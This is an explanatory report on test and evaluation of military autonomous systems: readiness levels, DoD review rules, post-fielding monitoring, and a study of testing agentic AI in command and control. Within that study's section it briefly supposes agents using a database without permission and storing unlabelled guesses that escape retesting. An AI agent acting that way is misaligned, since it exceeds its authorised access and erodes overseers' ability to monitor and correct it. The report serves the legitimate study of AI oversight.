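| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Engage | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Hold fire | Yes | No | No | – |

If engineers changed how closely the boat follows a target, they would be revising the "track" state, and DOT&E could direct extra tests of the boat's behaviour in that state. If an update instead let the boat go straight from "patrol" to "engage" when something approached very fast, the four states would stay the same, but the boat could fire without first tracking its target. The Department of Defense calls the table of transitions between states a state transition matrix, and a change to it may require a new operational test of the whole system.

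This works well for rules that engineers write by hand, but less well for learned software. Retraining the image recognition could change which boats the system treats as hostile without changing any cell of the table. The general requirement to retest after changes would still apply, but someone would have to judge how much testing was appropriate.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that the plans for testing are adequate. At the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor it in service.

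The patrol boat would need this review if the navy wanted to send it to hunt explosive boats near an enemy port, but not if it only defended a crewed warship against sudden attacks by explosive boats and an operator could stop it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases, but the clause that allows this doesn't cover the testing rules.

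Outsiders can't easily check how this works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Whether the directive has changed

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version by 3 September and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions.

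The department doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The rules above date from 2023, and anyone planning a test would need to confirm that they are still in force.

Beyond the testing rules, the revision might relax the requirements for human judgement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, according to a prediction in Small Wars Journal (2026). Congress may also put some of the directive's requirements into law, under a proposal covered in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published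 its article.

The 2023 text of the directive requires testers to verify that AI is robust and can be reprogrammed, but it gives no procedure or pass mark for either. NOTUS was therefore only partly right when it also reported that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Once the drone is in service, nobody knows where the mines are, so the navy can't measure what share of them the drone finds and has to watch for indirect signs of trouble. One cause of trouble is data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from those the developers and testers used. For example, winter storms might stir up sediment and blur the sonar images.

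Suppose the software marked 4% of objects as doubtful during the operational test, and the navy set an alarm at 8%. In the fourth month of service, the figure reaches 11%. The software may be missing mines, or the drone may have moved to a rockier area. The navy would have to check a sample of places independently to find out which.

The Department of Defense requires programme offices to decide in advance what will trigger further operational testing. Test organisations must support automatic alerts and ways of shutting a system down, putting it into a safer mode or restoring an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version helps if a bad update caused the problem, but not if sea conditions have changed, since the old software was not exposed to those conditions either.

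When developers change the software, testers use regression testing to check that it can still do what it did before. They rerun a fixed library of test cases, automatically where possible. Suppose a new version of the drone's software succeeds on 25 stored missions that the old version failed, but fails on 15 that the old version completed. The total rises from 450 to 460 out of 500, but if all 15 new failures are on mud, a detachment that works in muddy estuaries should keep the old version for now.

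Tests against a stored library can't show how sailors will handle an updated system. An update that helps the system find more mines might also send operators three times as many doubtful images, and evaluators would need to test it with a crew to learn whether the operators could keep up. It seems reasonable to approve small changes on automated tests alone, and to bring back a crew when an update changes what the operator sees or has to do.

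### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

DoD Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as with the drone's sonar software. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and other advanced types. The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

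This leaves out some important systems. Reinforcement learning produced some of the air-combat agents in DARPA's simulated dogfights, and language models are a form of generative AI. Such systems aren't exempt from operational testing, but the manual gives their evaluators no specific procedures. The manual isn't entirely consistent about this exclusion, since it tells planners to allow for "hallucinations", which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

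More guidance may be coming, since according to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems. But the department is already buying systems built on language models, and an order to write standards doesn't yet help an evaluator who has to test one this year.

### AI agents in military command

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* how much confidence existing test methods could justify in such systems.

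The study defines an agent as a system that combines an AI model with memory, software tools and a control program. It pursues a goal over many steps without being told how, and it may pass parts of the job to other agents. The study leaves out rule-based systems, classical machine learning and chatbots that keep no memory of earlier exchanges.

The researchers screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting each distinct activity that a document described in enough detail to show what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They also held about a dozen interviews with people in military testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system and compared those assumptions with seven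 properties of agents, such as persistent memory and freedom to choose information sources. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What ordinary tests assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of possible behaviour | It combines steps and tools in ways nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
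| The system's connections are fixed before deployment | It gains new tools, databases or fellow agents later |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its stored memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
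| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass work to each other in loosely worded messages |
| A person can step in to prevent harm | The person may not understand what it is doing, or have time to act |

One of the study's hypothetical cases shows the problem with memory. An agent keeps a naval task group's picture of nearby ships up to date and hands it from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside real observations without labelling either. The officer coming on watch can't tell them apart, and the guesses influence what the agent does later. The agent's behaviour has changed since the test, but its software version hasn't, so nothing triggers a retest. Wiping the memory would return the agent to the state that was tested, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

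In another case, an agent recommends how to move units around a theatre of war. One proposal would move a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another would move the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who groups similar outputs and samples one from each group might put both under "reassign a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In practice, one mistake can make the next more likely, or the agent may notice and correct its mistake, so testers can't calculate how often an agent will complete a task from its error rate on single steps. They have to run whole tasks many times and examine the path the agent took as well as the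 outcome, because an agent might reach a sensible plan after consulting a database it had no permission to use.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims about agents, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software blocks certain actions while the agent runs, or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. Even these claims depend on methods that are still maturing. The study doesn't assess how to show that people can supervise agents effectively, which is a large omission for systems that advise commanders.

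The study has other limits. The researchers ran no experiments and mostly inferred the gaps by comparing descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents. They saw no classified work, and public documents tend to omit the informal methods that experienced testers use. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. The reasoning about memory and changing inputs is convincing without an experiment, but the study can't show how often these problems would spoil a real test or how serious the consequences would be.

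DoD Manual 5000.101 already covers some of what such systems would need, including monitoring for drift and attention to behaviour that changes as a system learns. It doesn't explain how to establish a new baseline for an agent whose memory has changed, and Richard and colleagues found no established method for doing so. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A navy might, for example, approve the ship-tracking agent for 90 days and withdraw it unless new tests supported an extension. Someone would still have to choose that period with little evidence so far on how quickly an agent's behaviour changes in service.

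## How test results become a technology readiness level

The mine-search drone's trials produce scores, fault reports and many hours of sonar data. Because no formula converts these results into a readiness level, a small team of experts compares them with the official description of each level and judges which description they satisfy.

Suppose the drone's recognition software finds 95% of the mines in each of three tests. A test on an office computer using stored images could support level 4. A test on the drone's own processor, connected to simulated versions of its other systems, could support level 5. A test inside a nearly final prototype on a sea range could support level 7. The level rises because the equipment is more complete and the conditions are more realistic in each test.

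The score still matters, because reviewers have to ask how the results compared with expectations and what went wrong. But the official tables include no pass mark or minimum number of trials, so they don't require the 22 straight successes that would show a success rate of at least 90% with 90% confidence. The Department of Defense calls the levels a benchmark that "should not substitute for professional judgment".

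### Planning the assessment and choosing the reviewers

Reviewers assign the levels in a technology readiness assessment. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out five steps: plan the assessment and pick a team, identify the critical technologies, rate each one, write a report, and use the findings. GAO consulted more than 180 experts to write the guide and found no widely accepted procedure. Scientists, programme managers and systems engineers approached readiness differently, which could produce different results.

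The Department of Defense built its 2023 guidebook around the same five steps. A newer edition is dated February 2025. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, still linked to it in June 2026. According to AFACPO, a website that lists acquisition guidance, the new edition covers assessment methods, roles, the choice of critical technologies and plans for maturing them. The 2023 edition covers these too, but its legal passages predate the current law on Milestone B, so anyone preparing an assessment should work from the newer edition.

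The plan states the assessment's purpose, the definitions the team will use, how long the team has and how it will handle disagreements. Some assessments support a formal decision, such as Milestone B. Developers also do less formal assessments to track their own progress, and GAO accepts a lighter procedure for those.

A typical team has three to five experts with recent experience in the relevant fields and no stake in the programme. The drone's team might include specialists in sonar, underwater navigation and machine learning, and someone who has hunted mines. Their independence is limited because the programme manager usually assembles the team, briefs it, proposes the first list of critical technologies and supplies the test data. If the programme can't find fully independent experts, the Department of Defense suggests having a separate board check the team's work. It also warns that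 contractors tend to be optimistic about maturity, especially before the government awards a contract. The reviewers therefore need access to the engineers and the original data as well as the manager's summary.

### Choosing the critical technologies

The team rates only the drone's critical technologies. GAO gives programme managers two lists of questions for identifying them. The technical questions include whether a technology is new, has been modified, or has to perform beyond anything it has demonstrated. The other list covers whether a poor understanding of the technology could seriously affect the programme's cost, schedule or performance. A technology goes on the initial list of critical technologies if the answer to at least one question on each list is "yes". The drone's recognition software clearly qualifies, unlike its steel lifting hook.

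Critical technologies in past American systems include collision-avoidance algorithms for an uncrewed aircraft, a neural network that identifies unexploded munitions, and commercial speech-recognition software in a combat system. As with the speech software, an existing technology can be critical if its military use differs enough from its commercial use. The Department of Defense warns managers against leaving out a technology because it has worked well elsewhere. For autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles, it suggests asking how much autonomy the system needs, whether the autonomous modes pose safety concerns, whether control depends on new AI, and whether users would have to place unprecedented trust in the machine.

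The reviewers also have to describe each technology specifically enough to test it. "Recognising mines in sonar images" is about right, but "the drone's autonomy" is too broad because it could work well in one respect and badly in another.

Listing too many critical technologies can divert money from those that most need work, but a short list can omit something that later causes a failure. When the drone ran low on charge in a crosscurrent, the immediate cause was that its planner had ordered many second looks at doubtful objects. The planner used simple, hand-written rules, so a team looking only for advanced technology might have left it off the list.

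### Evidence for levels 4 to 9

The table summarises what reviewers look for, based on the Department of Defense's separate descriptions for hardware and software.

| Level | What developers test | Where they test it | Results that reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Basic components joined in rough form, or a stand-alone software prototype | Laboratory | The parts work together, and developers can estimate how far they are from the final system |
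| 5 | Components with realistic supporting parts, or software on a processor like the intended one | Relevant environment, often simulated | Performance compares well with expectations, and developers can explain how the test differed from real use |
| 6 | A prototype near the planned performance, weight and volume, or software partly integrated with existing systems | Relevant environment | It works on realistic, full-scale problems, and there are plans to fix the faults |
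| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned design | Operational environment | It works there, and developers have measured the software's critical properties, including cyber security, against requirements |
| 8 | The finished system | The full range of expected conditions | It meets its specifications, and developers have dealt with all serious software defects |
| 9 | The finished system | Mission conditions | It succeeds in its missions, and a support team is in place to correct software defects |

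For level 8, the official hardware table lists developmental testing of the finished technology inside its intended weapon system. For level 9, it lists reports from operational testing. The drone's bench trials, runs on a surrogate vehicle and first sea trials come much earlier and could provide evidence for levels 4 to 7.

The same kind of test can support different readiness levels for hardware and software. The Department of Defense considers level 4 reasonable for missile components after hardware-in-the-loop tests on a bench. For software, the description of level 5 includes running on a representative processor with simulated connections to existing systems. The difference makes sense because a bench test reproduces most of what software encounters but none of the acceleration and vibration of a missile's flight.

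A technology can also receive a high readiness level from an operational test in which the system as a whole does badly. In the earlier example, the sailors took so long to repair the drone that it was available only 73% of the time. A readiness assessment mainly covers technical performance and may leave out reliability, safety and operational suitability. Reviewers could therefore rate the sonar at level 9 based on a test in which evaluators found the drone unsuitable.

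### Relevant and operational environments

The Department of Defense says the environment is perhaps the hardest part of a technology readiness level to interpret. The demanding conditions of a relevant environment must represent the full range of intended uses, so one or two demonstrations in favourable conditions aren't enough. Developers can test a technology across the whole range, or test it in the most important uses and apply an accepted method of analysis to the rest.

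Engineers can use tests at 30 metres to calculate the water pressure on the drone's hull at 50 metres. But they have to test the recognition software on both sand and mud, because no accepted theory lets them calculate how well it will work on mud from its results on sand.

The test conditions that matter depend on the technology. Motion nearly always matters for missile guidance, so developers normally have to carry a missile's sensor on an aircraft or missile to reach level 5, and put it on a prototype or surrogate missile to reach level 6. If motion were unimportant, the sensor might reach level 5 in a test from a tower overlooking its targets, provided that the tower gave the right range and angle.

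An operational environment has to be realistic enough to expose unknown design problems. For software, reviewers also look for realistic computing loads, real user interaction, security threats and communications delays. If the drone were tested on a range with a perfect radio link and no other traffic, it would be in real water, but its software wouldn't be in a fully operational environment.

The Department of Defense advises the team to define both environments before it considers any ratings. Otherwise the team would be tempted to define a "relevant environment" as whatever conditions the completed tests included.

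### Agreeing on a rating and writing the report

The assessment of each technology usually has one of three outcomes. The team may agree on a level because the prototype, the test conditions and the results were all adequate. It may ask the programme manager for more evidence, often several times. Occasionally it can't assign a level because the tests were too unrealistic and the results inconclusive.

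Test evidence often doesn't match the description of a readiness level exactly. A naval drone's software might have run in a near-final prototype, as level 7 requires, but only in a sheltered bay. The reviewers would have to decide whether the bay was similar enough to the waters where the navy plans to use the drone. Another team could reasonably disagree, so their report has to explain the reasoning and cite the exact pages of the test documents. The programme manager checks the facts and can attach a written objection.

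A rating also goes out of date. No official rule sets how long it stays valid, but the experts GAO consulted generally said one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. If developers retrain the drone's software every week, they may have replaced the version the reviewers rated by the time officials meet, so the report should at least identify that version.

If a technology falls short, the manager can look for an alternative, change the requirements or write a technology maturation plan, which lists the further work with its cost, schedule and fallback options. Some steps up the scale may take more effort than others. Going from level 3 to level 4 might take a few weeks in a laboratory, while going from level 6 to level 7 might require a new prototype and a season of testing at sea.

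### The legal requirement at Milestone B

The law on Milestone B refers to technology "demonstrated in a relevant environment" but doesn't specify a readiness level. The Department of Defense interprets this as level 6. A literal reading would also allow level 5, since components at that level have worked in a relevant environment, though not yet as part of a representative prototype.

In December 2024, Congress replaced the certification in *Title 10* of the United States Code with a list of factors to consider. It also required the official in charge to ensure that there is enough information about the programme to justify starting full engineering development. The congressional defence committees receive a written record of the decision within 15 days and can ask for an explanation or the underlying documents.

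The official may withdraw the approval if its basis changes, for example if later trials show that the drone's software doesn't work on mud. The programme manager must notify the official of any such change immediately.

Congress also abolished the waiver, though the 2023 guidebook still explains how to request one. Previously, to meet critical national security objectives, an official could approve a programme without the certification, but its budget documents then had to state prominently that it hadn't met the requirements. The public could therefore at least see that a programme was going ahead with undemonstrated technology. The written record now has to confirm only that the official considered the question, so the committees may have to ask for more information.

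The largest programmes undergo an independent technical risk assessment, in which technology is one of eight areas. When this assessment takes place, the Department of Defense doesn't require a separate readiness report, but the programme must still assess and document the maturity of each critical technology.

### Applying a prototype's results to a new system

A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular use. Suppose the drone eventually passes its operational test, and reviewers rate its recognition software at level 9. The navy then proposes using the same software in a much larger undersea vehicle that would patrol northern waters for two weeks at a time. The software is still at level 9 in the drone, but reviewers have to rate it again for the new vehicle. They would compare the two uses by function, environment, scale and integration.

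The function may have changed. The drone looks for mines lying on the seabed, and if the new vehicle also has to find half-buried ones, the old results provide little evidence of whether it can.

A new environment can require a new assessment even if the equipment stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle developed for the desert that the armed forces want to send to the jungle. Another example is a helmet-mounted display. Trials of early versions by helicopter pilots and armoured vehicle commanders supported level 6. For the display to reach level 7 for infantry use, the military would have to test it with soldiers on foot, who walk long distances in bad weather and may come under fire.

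Scale matters most for physical technologies. *Evaluation of Technological Readiness in Mixed Maturity Sub-systems* (Ning, Russell and Flawith, 2024) describes undersea vehicles that propel themselves by changing their buoyancy. This works efficiently in small vehicles, which need only a small change in buoyancy. A large vehicle needs a much bigger change, which can take a lot of power and complicated machinery, so success in a small vehicle doesn't show that the method is ready for a large one.

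Integration covers everything the technology connects to. The recognition software might have had its own processor in the drone but have to share one with navigation and communications in the larger vehicle, which could make it interpret images too slowly. The larger vehicle might also carry the sonar higher above the seabed, producing coarser images.

If the two uses match closely in all four respects, the drone's results should count almost in full. If the northern seabed is very different and nobody has connected the software to the new vehicle, reviewers might lower the rating to level 4 or 5. Because the software already exists, developers wouldn't have to repeat years of work. If it works well in the new conditions, a few months of tests could restore most of its rating.

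### A missile safety system tested on a crewed aircraft

When armed forces test a missile, they usually fit it with a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the missile strays towards people. Traditionally, a person on the ground sends the command by radio. This is becoming impractical as missiles fly beyond the line of sight, so engineers have developed autonomous systems that compare the missile's satellite position with stored boundaries and determine on board whether to end the flight. Vertical launch systems already use this technology, but American weapon programmes have not widely adopted it.

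*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes how a US Navy team tested a flight termination system on a crewed NASA aircraft on 13 September 2025. The crew deliberately flew across virtual boundaries, and the system correctly detected each breach, generated a termination command and transmitted it. It also issued the command after a simulated loss of the satellite signal, and it disabled itself after passing a set point, as programmed. The radio link captured more than 99.99% of the data, with brief losses when the aircraft banked. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

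Agte and colleagues conclude that the flight raised the system's readiness level. Their conclusion is convincing for the decision software, which received the same kinds of data through the same kinds of connections as it would in a missile. It is less convincing for the physical unit, because the team had to mount it differently and a crewed aircraft doesn't accelerate or vibrate like a missile. When acceleration and vibration matter to a component, the Department of Defense suggests level 5 after a flight on a surrogate missile, and level 6 only after a flight on a prototype that moves like the real one. A review team might therefore rate the software higher than the unit that contains it. Reviewers would also want to know how quickly the command followed each breach, since a missile travels much further than an aircraft in the same time.

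Agte and colleagues also use the official terms loosely, describing the flight's setting as "relevant" (a level 6 term) in some places and "operational" (a level 7 term) in others. They think an informed expert can usually place a technology at one level, or at least within a band of two, such as 6 or 7. That is precise enough for many purposes, but a band of 6 or 7 doesn't settle whether the technology has reached the level the department expects before production starts.

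Agte and colleagues took part in the project, so their paper isn't an independent assessment. But their approach has the advantage that no missile programme depended on the result, so the engineers could find a fault, redesign the system and fly it again. A team whose failure would delay a missile has more reason to avoid difficult tests.

### Rating the drone's sonar, navigation and software

Suppose the navy assesses the drone for Milestone B after its first sea trials, before ordinary sailors have used it. The reviewers pick three critical technologies and give them these ratings.

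| Technology | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | The navy already uses this model on another vehicle, and it worked in the prototype at sea in all the required conditions | 7 |
| Navigation | It worked in the prototype on four-hour runs, and engineers have calculated its accuracy over 20 hours | 6 |
| Recognition software | It worked at sea on sand, but engineers have tested it on mud only with stored images on a bench | 5 |

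The sonar might deserve a 9 on the other vehicle. It gets a 7 here because the drone is still a prototype.

The navigation rating depends on a calculation from the sea trials, in which the drone's estimated position drifted by about two metres per hour. At that rate, the error would reach 40 metres after 20 hours, below the 50 metres at which the drone must stop searching. Engineers understand this kind of drift fairly well, so the reviewers accept the calculation for level 6. But the error could grow faster late in a mission, so they would want full-length runs before considering level 7.

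The bench tests support only level 5 for the recognition software, which has to work on firm mud as well as sand. It would have reached level 6 if the navy wanted to search only sand.

The average of the three levels, (7 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 6, is a poor measure of the drone's readiness because the levels are ranks, and the gap between 5 and 6 may represent much more or much less work than the gap between 6 and 7. Averaging also lets an excellent sonar offset software that misses mines on mud. Raising the sonar to level 9 would lift the average to 6.7 without making the drone any better at recognising mines.

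The lowest level is a better guide to the decision because the drone needs all three technologies to find a mine. But reporting only "level 5" would leave out that the sonar and navigation are ready and that the software falls short only on mud. Officials need the separate ratings and the reasons for them. They could then pay for sea trials on mud or start with a version of the drone that searches only sand.

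Even three ratings of 6 or higher wouldn't show that the technologies work together. The drone that ran low on charge in a crosscurrent had working sonar, navigation and recognition software. (Engineers have proposed separate scales for integration and for whole systems.)

### Large undersea vehicles

Real undersea vehicles combine mature and immature technologies in much the same way. Ning and colleagues reviewed 499 sources on large uncrewed undersea vehicles, and several vehicles in service or close to it. They assigned a readiness level to the technology in each source, mostly by their own judgement. The table gives some of the results.

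| Technology | Level |
|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries and standard electric motors | 8–9 |
| Hull materials | 8–9 |
| Hull structures | about 6–9 |
| Control of battery temperature | 4–7 |
| Software with communication interfaces | 2–5 |
| Control and learning methods for autonomy | often 3–4 |

Inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the vehicle's own movements, was also mature, but only with frequent corrections. Without them, its errors build up on long missions. A single level for "navigation" would hide this, because the rating depends on how long the vehicle has to stay submerged.

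Ning and colleagues rate a large undersea vehicle as a whole "at most 4", which corresponds to rough components working together in a laboratory. That is hard to reconcile with their own list of vehicles, which includes Kongsberg's Hugin, already in active use. The rating makes more sense for a vehicle that would make its own decisions in complex, changing waters, since they found no proven maritime example of one. They also call propulsion and energy "notably immature" relative to what the whole system needs, despite high ratings for the batteries and motors. A battery can be fully proven and still be too heavy or too weak for a particular long-range vehicle.

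Basing the ratings on a survey of publications could make them too low or too high. Researchers publish more about unsolved problems than about equipment that works, and companies and navies keep many of their test results secret, so the survey may underrate technology that is already in use. It may overrate a product if the main source is the manufacturer's description. A formal review team would have the test data and could question the engineers.

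Ning and colleagues accept that their method is suitable only for comparing technologies with one another. That comparison seems useful, because the autonomy ratings are so far below those for batteries and motors that moderate errors wouldn't change the ranking. A navy planning to buy such a vehicle could reasonably spend its first test money on the autonomy, and use results from its own prototype to assign the levels for Milestone B.

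## Where the nine-level scale fits autonomy badly, and the proposed alternatives

The ratings of 7, 6 and 5 for the mine-search drone's sonar, navigation and recognition software don't show how often the drone succeeds or whether sailors can operate it, among other things a navy would want to know before buying it. Users of the scale have complained about such gaps for years, in ordinary machinery as well as autonomous systems. Engineers have responded with so many extra scales that it is now hard to choose among them.

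Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, interviewed 19 employees of seven organisations about using the scale and identified 15 difficulties, which concern the complexity of systems, the planning and review of assessments, and the validity of the ratings. (Three of the researchers, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, had already described 15 such difficulties in *Technology readiness levels at 40* (2015).) They then surveyed practitioners using a best-worst experiment, in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists. This makes people choose between difficulties, when they might call all 15 serious if they scored each one separately. The study is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but interviews and surveys can't show how often a misleading rating led to a bad decision.

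### Five objections and the replies to them

A readiness level shows that a technology has worked, but not how often. If one prototype drone completes a single mission on a realistic range and another completes 22 in a row, reviewers could place both at level 7. With 90% confidence, the single mission supports only the claim that the success rate is above 10%, while the 22 missions support the claim that it is above 90%. Defenders of the scale can reply that test agencies measure reliability separately, and that no fixed number of trials would suit both a battery and a neural network. Both points are fair, and reviewers can report the number of trials and failures beside the level. But an official who sees only the level may assume that someone has also checked the drone's reliability.

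The environment is a harder problem. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. An AI model, however, might reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, software that recognises targets in clear weather may miss them in fog. Spacecraft are also difficult to test, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, because engineers can't fully reproduce space on the ground, and a failed trial in orbit could cause a collision whose debris causes more collisions.

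No grading scheme could certify a machine for conditions that nobody foresaw, but reviewers can specify which conditions a rating covers. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) recount in *RAIL* that researchers for the European Commission plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality and found that only narrow applications reached the highest levels. A level therefore means little without a stated scope. The drone's software, for example, was rated 5 only because the navy also wanted to search mud.

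Reviewers also rate technologies one at a time, while autonomous systems often fail because of how their parts interact, as the drone did in the crosscurrent. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) describes a level as indicating the technical risk remaining in "each independent technology". One answer is that levels 7 and above already require a working prototype, and a review team may list a combined function, such as "deciding when to take a second look", as a critical technology. Listing a combined function works if the team thinks of the right combination in advance.

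The scale also suits a design that stays the same between reviews. A ship's gearbox may change once in ten years, so engineers can reassess it after each change. If the drone's software is retrained every week, a rating remains accurate for the version assessed, but that version is soon out of use.

Finally, the levels provide little information about a system's users or enemies. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the traditional scale assumes a human controller, who brings values and an understanding of context that a machine lacks. Operational testing examines both users and enemies and can support a level 9 rating, but by then changing the design is expensive. Several of the alternatives below address users earlier. None has a separate scale for the enemy, perhaps because a rating for resistance to attack would become outdated as soon as the enemy tried something new.

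### Separate ratings for readiness and trust

The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, set up a group on autonomy in 2019. It produced the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, which grade a system's autonomy and people's trust in it on separate scales from 1 to 9. Hobbs and colleagues intend the STAR levels to supplement the standard technology readiness scale.

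The autonomy rating covers how well developers have shown that the software behaves correctly, how realistic the test conditions were, how finished the code is, and how well operators can work with the software. At level 5, for example, the software must run in real time on highly realistic inputs, such as recordings from past missions, and the display must show operators how the software perceives its surroundings and makes decisions.

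The trust rating depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. That person is the designer at levels 1 and 2 and a tester at levels 3 and 4. An operator must accept the performance in simulation at level 5, in an operational environment at level 7, and across many conditions, including some known to cause errors, at level 8. At level 9, the whole community of operators must accept it. No ordinary sailor has operated the mine-search drone yet, so its trust rating can't exceed 4, however good its sea trials were.

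High trust in a system with low readiness invites overconfidence, while a ready system that people don't trust may go unused. But the trust scale measures whether people accept a system, and their judgment can be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to assume automation is perfect and then lose trust quickly after an error. One pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off. A trust rating could therefore fall after one error in a good system, or stay high for a bad system whose errors nobody had noticed.

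The worked example is a hypothetical spacecraft that uses a neural network to dock with another. At level 7 it flies in orbit but practises against a simulated target, so there is no risk of a collision with the target. At level 8 it approaches a real one, planning each move but needing permission before making it. NASA had already built trust in a similar way with AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets for Mars rovers. NASA first sent it to the rover Opportunity in December 2009, nearly six years after landing, when the main mission was over and a failure would have mattered less. Operators let it plan more and more of the steps before allowing it to carry out an observation. Curiosity has used it routinely since 2016, and the latest rover, Perseverance, had it from the start of its main mission.

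AEGIS supports the gradual approach, but it predates the STAR levels and doesn't validate them. Hobbs and colleagues were still asking readers to report any use of the levels, successful or not. Their definitions also need editing, because the description of the code at level 7 repeats the level 3 description word for word. It calls for only "early prototypes", although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This is presumably a mistake that a team trying to rate a real spacecraft would soon have noticed.

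### Levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. It added a level 0 for pure theory and specified the data that developers need at each level.

| Level | Main work | Data and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas and mathematics | None required |
| 1 | Small experiments on a model's properties | Sample data, real or synthetic |
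| 2 | Proof of principle in a simulated setting | Public benchmarks or simulated data, including unusual cases |
| 3 | Well-organised prototype code | Much the same data, with set portions for testing the code |
| 4 | Proof of concept in a real application | Real data that represent the intended use |
| 5 | A capability that other teams can use | Similar data, organised for more users |
| 6 | Code of product quality | Deliberately difficult inputs and data from other sources |
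| 7 | Integration with existing systems | A fixed reference data set, critical scenarios and checks for faulty data |
| 8 | The finished system in expected conditions | Trial runs on live data before anyone relies on the output |
| 9 | Service | Continuous monitoring of inputs and performance |

Only the head of the laboratory reviews level 0, while representatives of everyone with a stake in the system review level 8. A short "card" stays with the technology through the levels and records its data, assumptions and known weaknesses. According to the card for software that examines images of brain tissue, a change of imaging equipment would require retraining the whole model. A similar warning on the drone's card would stop another programme from assuming that the software works with any sonar.

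Two rules address the objections about interaction and retraining. A system takes the level of its least mature component, and any change to a deployed version returns it to level 7 or lower. If the drone's developers retrained its software every Monday and needed five days for the tests at levels 7 and 8, the drone would be at level 9 only two days a week. This accurately describes software under constant revision, but it is awkward for an official who has to report a single level to Congress.

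Lavin and colleagues describe their approach as proven, based on their own account of using it in civilian projects, including a recycling app and a particle-physics simulator. These cases show that developers can follow the process, but not how the same projects would have gone without it. In the recycling app, many problems appeared when the team joined the components, even though it had already validated most of them elsewhere.

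### Human Readiness Levels

The Department of Defense adopted the Human Readiness Levels in August 2025, using a 2021 standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The levels rate how ready a technology is for people to use safely and effectively. An official responsible for the adoption said the department previously had no way to quantify this in its programmes.

The scale runs from 1 to 9. As Hobbs and colleagues summarize it, at level 4 designers have tested parts of the user's job and compared design options. At level 5 they have evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission. Level 7 requires testing a range of tasks in an operational environment, with the system's hardware and software and "representative users". At level 9 the intended users operate the system successfully in service, and someone systematically monitors their errors and accidents.

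The human and technology levels should rise together, so a gap between them is a warning. Suppose the drone's sonar is at technology level 7, but designers have tested the operator's display only in pieces, so the human level is 4. The sonar could have reached level 7 with the manufacturer's engineers at the controls. Human level 7 requires tests with typical sailors, which might show that they need 12 hours to repair a fault that the engineers fix in one. Learning this before the design was final would be much cheaper.

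The US Army already uses the levels in developing software that helps soldiers plan and direct artillery fire. Its lead specialist there says they help the team find gaps between the system and its users and, for example, reduce how much soldiers must memorise. The Department of Defense expects early attention to users to reduce costs and errors. This is plausible, but its announcement gives no results from programmes that used the scale.

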